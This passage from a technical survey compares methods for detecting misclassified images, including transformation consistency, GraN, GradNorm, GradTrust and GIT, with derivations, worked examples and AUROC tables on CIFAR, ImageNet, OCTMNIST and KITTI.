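| Other corruptions, but no noise | +0.002 |
| Clean images | +0.009 |

The combined model therefore needed labelled examples of noise to learn to rely on the copies. Training on the wrong corruptions could even make LS and CD harmful. With every family except blur in the training data, adding them lowered the model's AUROC on blurred images by 0.046.

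The blur score needs no training, so someone who knows that a camera produces noisy images could switch to it without labelled examples, although Kalita and Singh identified blur as the best transformation from their test results. Knowing when to switch is harder, because the same kind of score does worse than the margin on other corruptions.

### Attacked images

An attack that makes a classifier very confident in the wrong label also distorts the original logits. Kalita and Singh used projected gradient descent to change each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. CS separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for MSP. CS also ranked errors better on a mixture of clean and attacked images, where it scored 0.87 and MSP scored 0.32.

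Measuring how far the penultimate features moved under the same six transformations separated attacked from clean images even better, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 depending on attack strength. An attacker who also optimises for stability can evade CS, but then far fewer attacks change the label.

### Stable but wrong answers on retinal scans

Consistency did worst on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans from *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a collection of small medical images. Each scan shows either a normal retina or one of three conditions. The frozen convolutional networks classified only 62% to 65% of the test scans correctly, but they gave more than 91% of the copies the same label as the original scan, which means that many of the wrong answers were also consistent.

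Kalita and Singh measure this with the consistency-accuracy gap, accuracy minus average CS. The gap was 0.629 − 0.930 = −0.301 for the frozen ResNet-18. On the other three datasets, no frozen network had a gap larger than −0.07.

Features learned from ImageNet photographs may not suit retinal scans, but that can't fully explain the gap. Retraining the whole ResNet-18 on the scans raised its accuracy to 74% and shrank the gap to −0.156. A ResNet-18 trained without ImageNet still had a gap of −0.206. Earlier in its training, when its accuracy was 62%, its gap was −0.331, about the same as the frozen network's.

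Another cause is that the classes are not equally common in the training and test data. Of the training scans, 47% were normal and only 8% showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, so a network trained on them learns to favour the common classes. The test set has equal numbers of all four classes because Yang and colleagues took it from a separate part of the original data. The frozen ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers.

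The standard correction adds log(test frequency / training frequency) to each class's logit. For drusen this is log(0.25/0.08), or about 1.14, and for normal scans it is log(0.25/0.472), or about −0.64. The drusen logit therefore rises by almost 1.8 relative to the normal logit.

Comparing copies can't reveal this kind of bias, because a constant that favours common classes affects the logits of the original and all its copies equally and so cancels out of the displacement.

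Across 33 runs, the correction shrank the average gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162, and raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. This required knowing the true class frequencies in the test set. When Kalita and Singh estimated them from unlabelled scans, the correction shrank the gap by only about 15%.

They also produced stable errors on purpose by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training set and training a new last layer on the rest. The network then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but 82% of the copies of those images kept the same predicted label. The gap grew from −0.060 to −0.175, and correcting for the class frequencies brought it back to −0.083.

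Class frequencies often change in medicine because diseases are more common in some places than in others. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) studied 30 medical classification tasks and found that adjusting the logits to the expected frequencies lowered the penalty from wrong decisions by 25% on average. But the correction doesn't always help. In *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification*, Tachibana, Nagasaka and colleagues (2025) found that performance depended far more on how well a network's features separated the cell types than on how much the frequencies changed. Their rule for deciding when to correct had an AUROC of only 0.610.

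Changed class frequencies don't account for all the stable errors on the retinal scans either. The frozen networks still had a gap of about −0.10 to −0.13 on the validation scans, which have the same class frequencies as the training set. Kalita and Singh don't explain this gap.

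## GraN: reading errors from the size of the gradient

Two images can get the same softmax probabilities even when the earlier layers process them very differently. GraN, short for "gradient's norm", therefore uses those layers as well as the output to detect errors. It treats the predicted class as the correct label and measures the size of the loss gradient for each layer's weights, which indicates how much a training step would change them.

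### Using the prediction as the label

In training, a loss function measures how far a prediction is from the known label. The usual loss is L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier gives the true class y. The loss is 0 when p_y is 1 and grows as p_y falls. The gradient contains one number per weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation computes these numbers in one backward pass, starting at the last layer. A training step then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

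The true label is not available at run time, so *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2018) uses the predicted class ŷ instead and computes the gradient of −log p_ŷ without updating the weights. A large gradient means that the network would have to relearn a lot if ŷ were the true class. The paper calls this "re-learning-stress" and treats it as a sign of an error.

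### The gradient in the last layer

The last layer computes the logits z = Wφ + b from the penultimate features φ. W holds one row of weights per class, and b holds the constants. Written in terms of the logits, the loss is

L = −z_ŷ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Its derivative with respect to zₖ is pₖ − 1 for the predicted class and pₖ for every other class. As a vector this is p − e_ŷ, where e_ŷ has a 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere. Each weight Wₖⱼ multiplies the feature φⱼ on its way to the logit zₖ, so the chain rule gives

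∂L/∂W = (p − e_ŷ)φᵀ

The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of all entries. Every entry is one number from p − e_ŷ times one number from φ, so the sum splits into two factors:

‖∂L/∂W‖₁ = 2(1 − p_ŷ)‖φ‖₁

The factor of 2 appears because 1 − p_ŷ is counted twice, once for the predicted class and once as the total probability of the other classes.

Suppose p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and ‖φ‖₁ = 10. Then p − e_ŷ = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the absolute values add up to 0.6, and the norm is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

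In the last layer, the gradient norm is therefore proportional to 1 − MSP times the feature norm. It can rank two answers differently from MSP only if their feature norms differ. An answer with an MSP of 0.8 and a feature norm of 20 has a gradient norm of 2 × 0.2 × 20 = 8, so it looks less reliable than the answer above, although the classifier is more confident in it.

That reordering helps only if errors tend to have larger feature norms than correct answers of the same confidence. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) shows that MSP already gives the best possible ranking if MSP equals the true chance of being right on each image. The feature norm can therefore improve the ranking only where MSP is miscalibrated, and only if the norm reflects how MSP differs from that true chance.

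### Smoothing the image first

*GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) blurs the image slightly and computes the gradient for the blurred copy, but keeps the label predicted for the original. If the blurred copy of the image above gives p = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) with the same feature norm, the difference from the original label is (−0.7, 0.6, 0.1) and the gradient norm rises from 6 to 14. It would be only 8 with the label predicted for the copy.

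If blurring changes nothing, the norm stays at 6. An uncertain but stable answer therefore gets a high norm, whereas the KL-divergence score of Bahat and colleagues would be zero.

The full method has five steps:

1. Classify the image and record the predicted class ŷ.
2. Smooth the image with a Gaussian kernel and classify the copy.
3. Compute the loss of the copy's output against ŷ and backpropagate it through the whole network.
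4. Add up the absolute values of the gradient in each layer, which gives one number per layer.
5. Feed these numbers to a logistic regression, which outputs the probability that ŷ is wrong.

In the 2020 experiments, the Gaussian kernel had a standard deviation of 0.4 pixels. This is a very light blur, since about 85% of each new value comes from the pixel itself if the Gaussian is sampled at the pixel centres. The logistic regression has one weight per layer and a constant, and fitting them requires labelled examples of right and wrong predictions.

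### What earlier layers can add

Backpropagation passes the error from the logits to the penultimate features as

Wᵀ(p − e_ŷ) = Σₖ pₖ(wₖ − w_ŷ)

where wₖ is the weight vector of class k. The result depends on which classes compete with the predicted one, which the norm in the last layer ignores. The toy network from the first section gave "cat" 0.705, "dog" 0.260 and "fox" 0.035, with the weight vectors (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 1). The signal passed back is about (−0.18, 0). If dog and fox swapped probabilities, it would be (−0.41, 0), more than twice as large, because the fox weights differ more from the cat weights. The last-layer norm would be the same in both cases.

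Each earlier layer's gradient is the error that reaches the layer multiplied by the layer's input activations, so it also reflects how the image passed through the network. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses gradients to find mislabelled training images, and it separates the error from the activations. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" has the activations of a cat and the error pattern of "dog".

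Earlier layers therefore hold information that MSP lacks, but that information may not be about errors. Oberdiek and colleagues found that adding gradient statistics from early layers didn't improve their logistic regressions. Lust and Condurache later split GraN's layers into ten consecutive groups and trained a detector on each. No group was consistently the best. In some tests almost any single group did as well as all the layers together, while in others every group did much worse.

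### Results on ordinary errors

Oberdiek and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison with MSP. They trained ten small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and tested each on 200,000 more. On these easy images, the gradient separated right from wrong predictions about as well as MSP did. Its L1 norm had an average AUROC of 0.9777, against 0.9782 for MSP. The best logistic regression, which combined gradient statistics from all layers with the entropy, reached 0.9779. A small neural network given the same kind of inputs reached only 0.946.

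In 2020, Lust and Condurache tested GraN on harder images, using small convolutional networks. They compared it with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) but not with MSP. LID measures how an image's activations lie relative to those of their nearest neighbours among 100 training images. On ordinary errors, GraN had an AUROC of 0.893 on CIFAR-10 and 0.919 on SVHN, compared with 0.873 and 0.835 for LID. On MNIST, GraN had a lower AUROC than LID, 0.933 compared with 0.974.

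The test sets were small because each contained only a fifth of the classifier's errors and an equal number of correct answers. The MNIST network was 96.89% accurate, so its test set had about 62 errors.

In *Efficient detection of adversarial, out-of-distribution and other misclassified samples*, Lust and Condurache (2021) switched to a 100-layer DenseNet and a 30-layer ResNet. They used validation data to choose the amount of smoothing and compared GraN with a detector based on the Mahalanobis score in every layer. They also added a simple baseline, the difference in the predicted class's probability between the original image and its blurred copy. The table shows the AUROC on ordinary errors.

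| Classifier | Probability difference | Mahalanobis | GraN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.797 | 0.510 | 0.877 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.780 | 0.542 | 0.852 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.849 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.870 |

GraN clearly outperformed the baseline, and Lust and Condurache take this as evidence that the gradient itself matters. But the baseline is weak. Like the KL-divergence score, it is zero when an answer is uncertain but stable, while GraN's last-layer norm still reflects the confidence. A fairer control would have been 1 − p_ŷ on the blurred copy, which is the last-layer norm without the features.

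MSP scores from other studies can't be compared directly with GraN's, because the classifiers differ. Zhu and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.91 with MSP on CIFAR-10, which is between GraN's two results on that dataset. The next section covers GIT, a detector that builds on GraN and whose baselines include GraN and GradNorm.

### Noise, attacks and unfamiliar images

Lust and Condurache also added noise to the images until the classifier got half of them wrong, then tested how well the detectors separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Every image in this test is noisy, so a detector can't succeed just by detecting noise. Averaged over noisy and ordinary errors on all three datasets, GraN's AUROC was 0.892, compared with 0.761 for the probability difference and 0.734 for Mahalanobis.

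They suggest that noise of this strength leaves images close to the decision boundary, where the features of correctly and incorrectly classified images are about equally far from those of the training images. Smoothing helped GraN most in these tests, which fits Kalita and Singh's finding that a blurred copy was the most useful one on noisy images. It is still unclear how much of GraN's success comes from the blur and how much from the gradients.

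The other tests instead measured how well the methods detect attacked images and images from other datasets (OOD images). GraN averaged 0.941 at separating attacked images from clean ones, against 0.938 for Mahalanobis and 0.897 for LID. On OOD images it averaged 0.987, slightly above Mahalanobis and well above ODIN, which slightly alters each image to raise the softmax confidence and averaged 0.924.

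Lust and Condurache trained a separate logistic regression for each attack, noise type and OOD dataset, using the same kind of examples it would be tested on. The same design works for many tasks, but no single trained detector handled all of them. Lust and Condurache leave unknown kinds of outlier to future work.

GraN is small and fast compared with competing detectors. For the CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 paper, it needed 35 parameters, whereas LID needed 307,266, mostly to store 100 training images. On the larger networks, GraN added 0.04 seconds for the DenseNet and 0.01 seconds for the ResNet, about half as long as Mahalanobis. The backward pass takes most of GraN's time.

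### Confident errors leave small gradients

If the classifier gives its answer a probability close to 1, p − e_ŷ is close to zero, and so is the gradient in every layer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Smoothing can make the gradient larger, but only if it changes the prediction. For stable errors like those on the retinal scans, the gradient stays small.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) found a similar limit in language models. It derives the squared gradient norm as an estimate of uncertainty about a network's weights. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, this estimate separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance. The paper attributes this result to cases where a model gets a fact wrong even though all plausible settings of its weights give the same answer.

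Computing the gradient for a different target label avoids the vanishing gradient. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* points out that when a network has fully fitted one label, the gradient for an alternative label is still substantial. Several detectors use such targets, although most were designed to find unfamiliar images, not errors.

### GradNorm's uniform target

GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li, in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed in 2021, replaces the predicted class with a uniform distribution over the C classes. The derivation is the same as before, with 1/C in place of each entry of e_ŷ:

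‖∂L/∂W‖₁ = ‖φ‖₁ Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|

For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and ‖φ‖₁ = 10, the absolute differences from 1/3 add up to about 0.73, so GradNorm is about 7.3. This is close to GraN's 6 but means nearly the opposite. If the probabilities sharpen to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), GraN's norm for the predicted class falls to 0.4 while GradNorm rises to about 12.9, so a large GradNorm is a reason to trust the image.

A larger feature norm also makes an answer more suspicious in GraN but less suspicious in GradNorm. Huang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have larger features than OOD images, so both factors in GradNorm tend to be larger for familiar images. When the target is the predicted class, the two factors have opposing effects, which probably helps explain why that version did much worse in their OOD tests.

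On ImageNet, GradNorm cut the average FPR95 for OOD images from 71.0% with the energy score to 54.7%. The last layer's gradient alone gave an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.811 for all layers together and 0.764 for the first block.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) then showed in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that the gradient wasn't necessary either. Multiplying the feature norm by the negative energy, which takes no backward pass, raised the average AUROC on the same ImageNet tests from 0.864 to 0.879. On small images, GradNorm's output factor alone reached 0.935, compared with 0.906 for GradNorm itself. Igoe and colleagues conclude that these detectors work because they combine the features with the output, and don't measure how much the network would have to learn.

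*Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) credits GradNorm with detecting misclassifications, but Huang and colleagues tested it only on OOD images, and its derivation gives no reason to expect it to beat MSP on ordinary errors.

### Confounding labels

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, use a "confounding label", which marks several classes as correct at once, or none. In their experiments, it marked all of them. They argue that a familiar image only requires the network to connect its existing features to the strange label, while an unfamiliar image would also require new features and so a larger gradient. Huang and colleagues expect the reverse for their uniform target, and Igoe and colleagues point out this conflict.

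Lee and AlRegib record the squared size of the gradient for each set of weights and train a small network on these numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the network separated CIFAR-10 test images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.998. It also distinguished clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones almost perfectly, even when the corruption was mildest. As an error detector, it would therefore raise many false alarms on mildly corrupted images that the classifier still labels correctly.

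*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to attacked images. *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis* (Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues) also considered classes other than the predicted one. It compared the directions of the gradients for all classes, but took those gradients with respect to the image instead of the weights. It also focused on OOD and attacked images.

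### A counterfactual score tested on ImageNet errors

*Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) does test ordinary errors, with 14 pretrained networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Its score, GradTrust, uses a target vector with ones for the most likely alternatives to the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. The loss is the mean squared difference between the logits and this target. GradTrust takes the variance of each class's last-layer gradient and divides the largest variance by the mean of the others.

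With a squared loss, the gradient for class k is a constant times (zₖ − cₖ)φ, where zₖ is the logit, cₖ is the target and φ is the feature vector. All classes share the same φ, so it cancels out of this ratio and only the logits remain. For the logits (10, 5, 4) and the target (0, 1, 1), the differences are 10, 4 and 3, and their squares are 100, 16 and 9. The score is 100 divided by the mean of the other two squares, 12.5, which gives 8. If the second logit were 9, the score would drop to about 2.7.

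GradTrust is thus similar to the logit margin and needs no gradient computation. Unlike the margin, it changes when the same number is added to every logit. In the first example, adding 5 to all three logits lowers the score from 8 to about 3.1, although the probabilities stay the same.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib sorted the images into 100 bins by score, plotted accuracy against the bins and reported the area under the curve. GradTrust had a larger area than MSP on all 14 networks, for example 92.1 against 72.9 on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and 87.8 against 86.0 on ViT-B/16. GradNorm's area was smaller than MSP's on all 14. Scoring by the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities gave a larger area than GradTrust on five of the newer networks, including ViT-B/16.

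These areas can't measure ranking alone, though. The standard AlexNet classifies about 56.5% of the images correctly. If each point on the curve gives the accuracy on all images above a given percentile, a perfect ranking has an area of a(1 − log a), where a is the classifier's overall accuracy. For AlexNet that is 88.8%, less than GradTrust's 92.1%. If each bin instead holds a separate hundredth of the images, every score must have the same area, 56.5%. The reported areas therefore probably also depend on how a score's values are spread, which would favour some scores over others for reasons unrelated to errors.

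A second oddity is that the baseline the paper labels negative log-likelihood is probably the highest logit. The logarithm of MSP ranks images exactly as MSP does, so the two should have equal areas, but on AlexNet they are 83.2 and 72.9. The Prabhushankar and AlRegib code repository also gives an example with an MSP of 0.905 and a "log-likelihood" of 9.18, although the logarithm of 0.905 is −0.10.

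Among the images on which GradTrust and MSP disagreed most, many of the misclassified ones with high MSP and low GradTrust showed two of the dataset's classes at once, such as a horn on a stage, or were mislabeled. In such cases the classifier's answer may be reasonable, and a detector gets credit for flagging an error that a person might not count as one.

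## GIT: combining gradients with image transformations

GraN compares a network's label for an image with its output for one slightly blurred copy. A light blur mostly removes fine noise, so it may do little to expose errors with other causes. *GIT* (gradients and invariance transformations; Lust and Condurache, 2023) therefore filters the image in several ways and computes a gradient for each copy. GIT separated right from wrong answers on noisy CIFAR-10 images far better than GraN. It is less clear whether GIT beats MSP on clean images, and how much the gradients contribute.

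### The generalization area

Lust and Condurache use the term "generalization area" for the region of possible images in which a network decides "reasonably correct". The idea goes back to their 2020 paper, *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, where they wrote of a "generalization envelope" enclosing the inputs that a network gets right.

The term "generalization area" is looser than the scope defined by Guérin and colleagues, which contains exactly the images a network labels correctly. The generalization area is a region where the network labels most images correctly. Nobody can determine its boundary, so in the experiments a wrong label from the network is the only sign that an image lies outside it.

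Lust and Condurache explain errors by limited invariance: an image leaves the generalization area when it varies by more than the network tolerates. GIT filters the image to bring it back, which can go three ways:

- If the label was right, the filter removes variation that the network already ignores. The output stays about the same and the gradients stay small.
- If the label was wrong and the filter brings the image back into the area, the new output contradicts the original label and the gradients are large.
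- If one filter fails to bring the image back, another may succeed.

They also set three objectives for a detector and its tests. The tests should include perturbations that occur in practice, such as sensor noise, not only attacks. A perturbed image should count as correct if the network still labels it correctly. And one detector should work for every cause of error, including causes absent from its training data.

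The second objective differs from common practice. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the layer-by-layer Mahalanobis detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* and tested how well it separates attacked images from clean ones. A detector can do that just by detecting the attack. In GIT's tests, images count as correctly classified when the attack on them fails, so detecting the attack doesn't help.

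### Four filters, one gradient each

GIT calls each filter and its gradient computation a stream. There are four:

- The Gaussian stream is GraN's light blur, which evens out random noise.
- The median stream replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If eight pixels in a 3×3 patch have the value 100 and a faulty one has 255, a plain average gives 117 but the median gives 100. This suits isolated corrupt pixels.
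- The Wiener stream assumes a known, constant level of noise and picks the filter with the smallest mean squared error. Lust and Condurache intend it for sensor noise and for blur from poor optics.
- The autoencoder is a small network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. For a 32×32 colour image, it squeezes 3,072 pixel values into 768 numbers. It trains only on the classifier's own training images, so it should redraw an unusual image to look more like those.

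Each stream repeats GraN's steps with its own filter. It computes the loss between the output for the filtered copy and the original label ŷ, adds up the absolute values of the gradient in each layer, and feeds these sums to its own logistic regression. A final logistic regression combines the four streams' probabilities into one probability that ŷ is wrong.

Checking an image with four streams takes five forward passes, four backward passes and one run of the autoencoder. For a network with 100 layers, the detector's five regressions have only about 400 parameters in total. Lust and Condurache fit the regression in each stream separately and use validation images to choose each filter's strength, for example a blur of 0.1 to 1.0 pixels. They also mention an extra stream for the unfiltered image, but their comparison of streams covers only the four filters.

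### One noisy photograph, step by step

Suppose a faulty sensor adds scattered black and white pixels to a photograph of a dog. The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.70, so the predicted label ŷ is "cat", which is wrong.

This example uses only the last layer to keep the arithmetic short. As derived in the section on GraN, that layer's gradient norm g equals 2(1 − p) times the size of the penultimate features, where p is the probability of "cat" in the copy's output. We assume that this size is 10 for every copy, and that each stream's regression computes t = 0.5g − 6 and converts t into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

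| Stream | Probability of "cat" for the copy | Gradient norm | Stream's probability of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.60 | 8 | 0.12 |
| Wiener | 0.45 | 11 | 0.38 |
| Autoencoder | 0.20 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Median | 0.10 | 18 | 0.95 |

The Gaussian blur only smears the bad pixels, so the network still predicts "cat". The median filter removes them, and the network then predicts "dog".

If the final regression gives the autoencoder and median streams a weight of 2, the other two a weight of 1, and uses a constant of −2.5, the sum is 0.12 + 0.38 + 2 × 0.88 + 2 × 0.95 − 2.5 = 1.66. This corresponds to a probability of 0.84, so the system would withhold the label. For a clean photograph of a cat that keeps a probability of 0.95 in all four copies, every norm is 1 and the final probability is 0.08.

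The logistic regression has fixed weights, so it adds up the four probabilities in the same proportions for every image, although Lust and Condurache write that the method decides automatically which stream is most relevant. A strong warning from a single stream can therefore be missed. If only the median stream had reacted in the example and the other three had stayed at 0.12, the final probability would have been 0.47.

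### Eleven kinds of test

Lust and Condurache tested GIT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet, with a ResNet and a DenseNet for each. For the three sets of small images, they used the trained networks that Lee and colleagues had released. They ran eleven tests per network:

- One used clean images: all the network's own errors and an equal number of correct answers.
- Three used natural noise: Gaussian noise, as in poor light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which imitates bit errors.
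- Four used attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down, in a single step. BIM repeats such steps, DeepFool looks for a small change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth is the Carlini–Wagner attack.
- Three mixed correctly classified images with OOD images.

They set the strength of the noise and the attacks so that the network misclassified half of the images. For the ResNet, this required a noise setting of 0.0057 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on SVHN, about five times as high.

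They compared GIT with the Mahalanobis detector, GraN and GradNorm. Every detector with trainable parts learned only from images attacked with FGSM and then had to cope with the other ten tests. These are some of the AUROC values:

| Test | Network | Mahalanobis | GraN | GradNorm | GIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | ResNet | 0.772 | 0.803 | 0.701 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | DenseNet | 0.499 | 0.792 | 0.783 | 0.872 |
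| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | ResNet | 0.719 | 0.728 | 0.635 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | DenseNet | 0.561 | 0.832 | 0.722 | 0.962 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ResNet | 0.451 | 0.816 | 0.623 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | ResNet | 0.842 | 0.797 | 0.597 | 0.813 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | DenseNet | 0.595 | 0.818 | 0.675 | 0.796 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | ResNet | 0.608 | 0.844 | 0.732 | 0.850 |
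| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | ResNet | 0.968 | 0.652 | 0.573 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 and LSUN scenes | DenseNet | 0.117 | 0.859 | 0.970 | 0.854 |

On clean, noisy and attacked images, GIT had the highest AUROC in 59 of 62 tests. Two of the three exceptions were on clean CIFAR-100 images, where Mahalanobis scored highest with the ResNet and GraN with the DenseNet. In the third, GraN was ahead by a tenth of a point.

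GIT's lead over GraN depended heavily on the dataset. Averaged over the three kinds of noise and both networks, it was about 15 points on CIFAR-10 but less than one point on ImageNet. Lust and Condurache left out the autoencoder on ImageNet because simple autoencoders work poorly on large images, which may partly explain the smaller lead there.

GIT did much worse on OOD images. A filter can't move a picture of an unknown class into the generalization area, because the network has no correct label for it. Three of the Mahalanobis scores for the ImageNet ResNet exactly match those Huang and colleagues published earlier for a DenseNet, so the ResNet's OOD results are best set aside. GIT won 8 of the remaining 21 OOD tests.

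### Why Mahalanobis collapsed

The Mahalanobis scores in this test are strikingly low. Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.999 for their detector on FGSM attacks against the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, but it scored 0.538 in GIT's test with the same network and kind of attack.

Most of that difference probably comes from what the detector has to distinguish. Lee and colleagues tested whether it could tell attacked images from clean ones, while Lust and Condurache tested whether it could tell attacked images the classifier labelled correctly from those it got wrong. Distance can't separate correctly and wrongly labelled attacked images, for the reason Lust and Condurache had already given for noisy images in the GraN tests. The attacks probably differed in strength too, since Lust and Condurache weakened theirs until half of them failed.

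The OOD results are similar. When Lee and colleagues tuned their detector on clean images and FGSM attacks, it separated CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet photographs, with an AUROC of 0.988. In GIT's test, its AUROC was 0.107. That is far below chance, so the features still held useful information, but the weights the detector had learned from successful and failed attacks were wrong for this task.

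Beating Mahalanobis is therefore weak evidence that a detector finds errors well. Shin and Kim point out that feature-based OOD scores like it consistently predict errors less well than MSP. GradNorm is also an OOD detector, so GraN is the only competitor designed to find wrong answers.

### Which filters help

Lust and Condurache tested several combinations of streams on CIFAR-10 with the DenseNet. The Gaussian stream alone is the same as GraN and has identical scores.

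| Test | Gaussian | Autoencoder | Both | Both and median | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.792 | 0.807 | 0.837 | 0.863 | 0.872 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.832 | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.962 |
| Impulse noise | 0.853 | 0.907 | 0.924 | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.859 | 0.769 | 0.811 | 0.862 | 0.854 |

Replacing the blur with the autoencoder raised the AUROC on Gaussian noise by ten points, more than all the other changes combined. The median filter helped more on impulse noise than on the other two kinds of noise, as expected from its design.

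They conclude that adding more streams improves detection, in any order. This roughly holds for the clean and attacked images. But the Wiener stream lowered the score on impulse noise and on two of the three OOD sets, and on LSUN all four streams together did no better than the blur alone. They tried only one order and never tested the median or Wiener filter alone.

Lust and Condurache don't report how often the network labels filtered copies of misclassified images correctly, which would test the theory behind GIT more directly. If the filters move these images back into the generalization area, the network should label many of the copies correctly. A large gradient shows only that the output for a copy disagrees with the network's original label, and the new label could also be wrong.

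### Why training on an attack works for noise

GIT did very well on noisy images even though its training data included none. To find out how much the training data matters, Lust and Condurache also trained one version on clean images only and another on all eleven test types together. They again used the DenseNet for CIFAR-10.

| Test | Trained on clean images | Trained on FGSM | Trained on all types |
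|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.877 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.613 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| FGSM | 0.527 | 0.975 | 0.969 |
| DeepFool | 0.170 | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| House numbers | 0.467 | 0.739 | 0.813 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.873 | 0.854 | 0.911 |

The detector failed on noise and attacks when it was trained on clean images. Its AUROC on DeepFool was 0.170, again far below chance, and reversing the score would have given 0.830. The features still separated right from wrong answers, but the learned weights ranked the two in the wrong order.

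Kalita and Singh saw a milder version of this. On noisy images, a combined score trained on clean images gained almost nothing from transformed copies.

FGSM probably transfers so well partly because it resembles noise. It shifts every pixel up or down by the same small amount, and averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of this pattern, as it does with random noise. In both cases, the added pattern often causes the wrong label, which then tends to lose support once a filter smooths the image. Lust and Condurache had already noted in the GraN paper that smoothing suits sensor noise best but also works against many attacks. Clean images have no added pattern to remove, so a detector trained on the classifier's errors on them sees few examples of this drop in support.

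The amount of training data may also matter. The FGSM set contains all 10,000 test images, 8,000 of them for training. A classifier that is 95% accurate makes only 500 errors on the clean images, so adding an equal number of correct answers gives a set of 1,000. Each stream has to learn roughly 100 weights from this set, for inputs that are closely related. Training on an equally small set of FGSM images would show which explanation matters more.

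The transfer to noise is therefore real, but it is between two similar kinds of change. The better results on OOD images in the last column don't show transfer, because the training data for that column included examples from the same OOD sets. Lust and Condurache recommend training on at least some images from each category.

### Do the gradients matter?

In an appendix, Lust and Condurache compare the full method with a version that uses only the last layer's gradient. For the DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the last layer alone had an AUROC of 0.873 on clean images and 0.964 on Gaussian noise, compared with 0.872 and 0.962 for all layers. The earlier layers clearly helped only on house numbers, where they raised the AUROC from 0.698 to 0.739. Lust and Condurache report similar results for other networks.

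This suggests that most of the computation is unnecessary for finding errors. As in the worked example, the last layer's norm depends only on the feature size and the probability the copy's output gives to the original label. Both are available after the forward pass, so this version of GIT doesn't need backpropagation.

It also brings GIT close to a much simpler score. If all copies had features of the same size and every stream had the same weight, the sum of the four norms would rank images by the average probability of the original label over the copies. This kind of average was the only copy-based score that beat MSP on clean images in Kalita and Singh's tests. Lust and Condurache didn't compare GIT with such an average, so GIT's success on noise may be due more to good filters than to gradients.

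Earlier layers can also matter for other methods, such as GradNorm. When Lust and Condurache extended GradNorm to all layers and added a trained regression, its AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.861 on FGSM but fell from 0.722 to 0.658 on Gaussian noise. GradNorm can't use filters in the same way because its target is always the uniform distribution, not the label predicted for the original image.

### Finding objects in street scenes

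The strongest evidence for the gradients comes from a different task, object detection on KITTI, a collection of images taken from a car. The network has to draw a box around each object in an image and name it. Lust and Condurache used a Single-Shot Detector, which proposes many candidate boxes and gives each one a class and a confidence. They computed GIT's gradients for every box and replaced the network's confidence with GIT's estimate.

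The measure is mean average precision (mAP), which rises when correct boxes have higher confidence than wrong ones. The baselines were Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble, each with ten predictions per image. GIT was trained only on clean images.

| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own confidence | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
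| Deep ensemble | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Output for blurred copy | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
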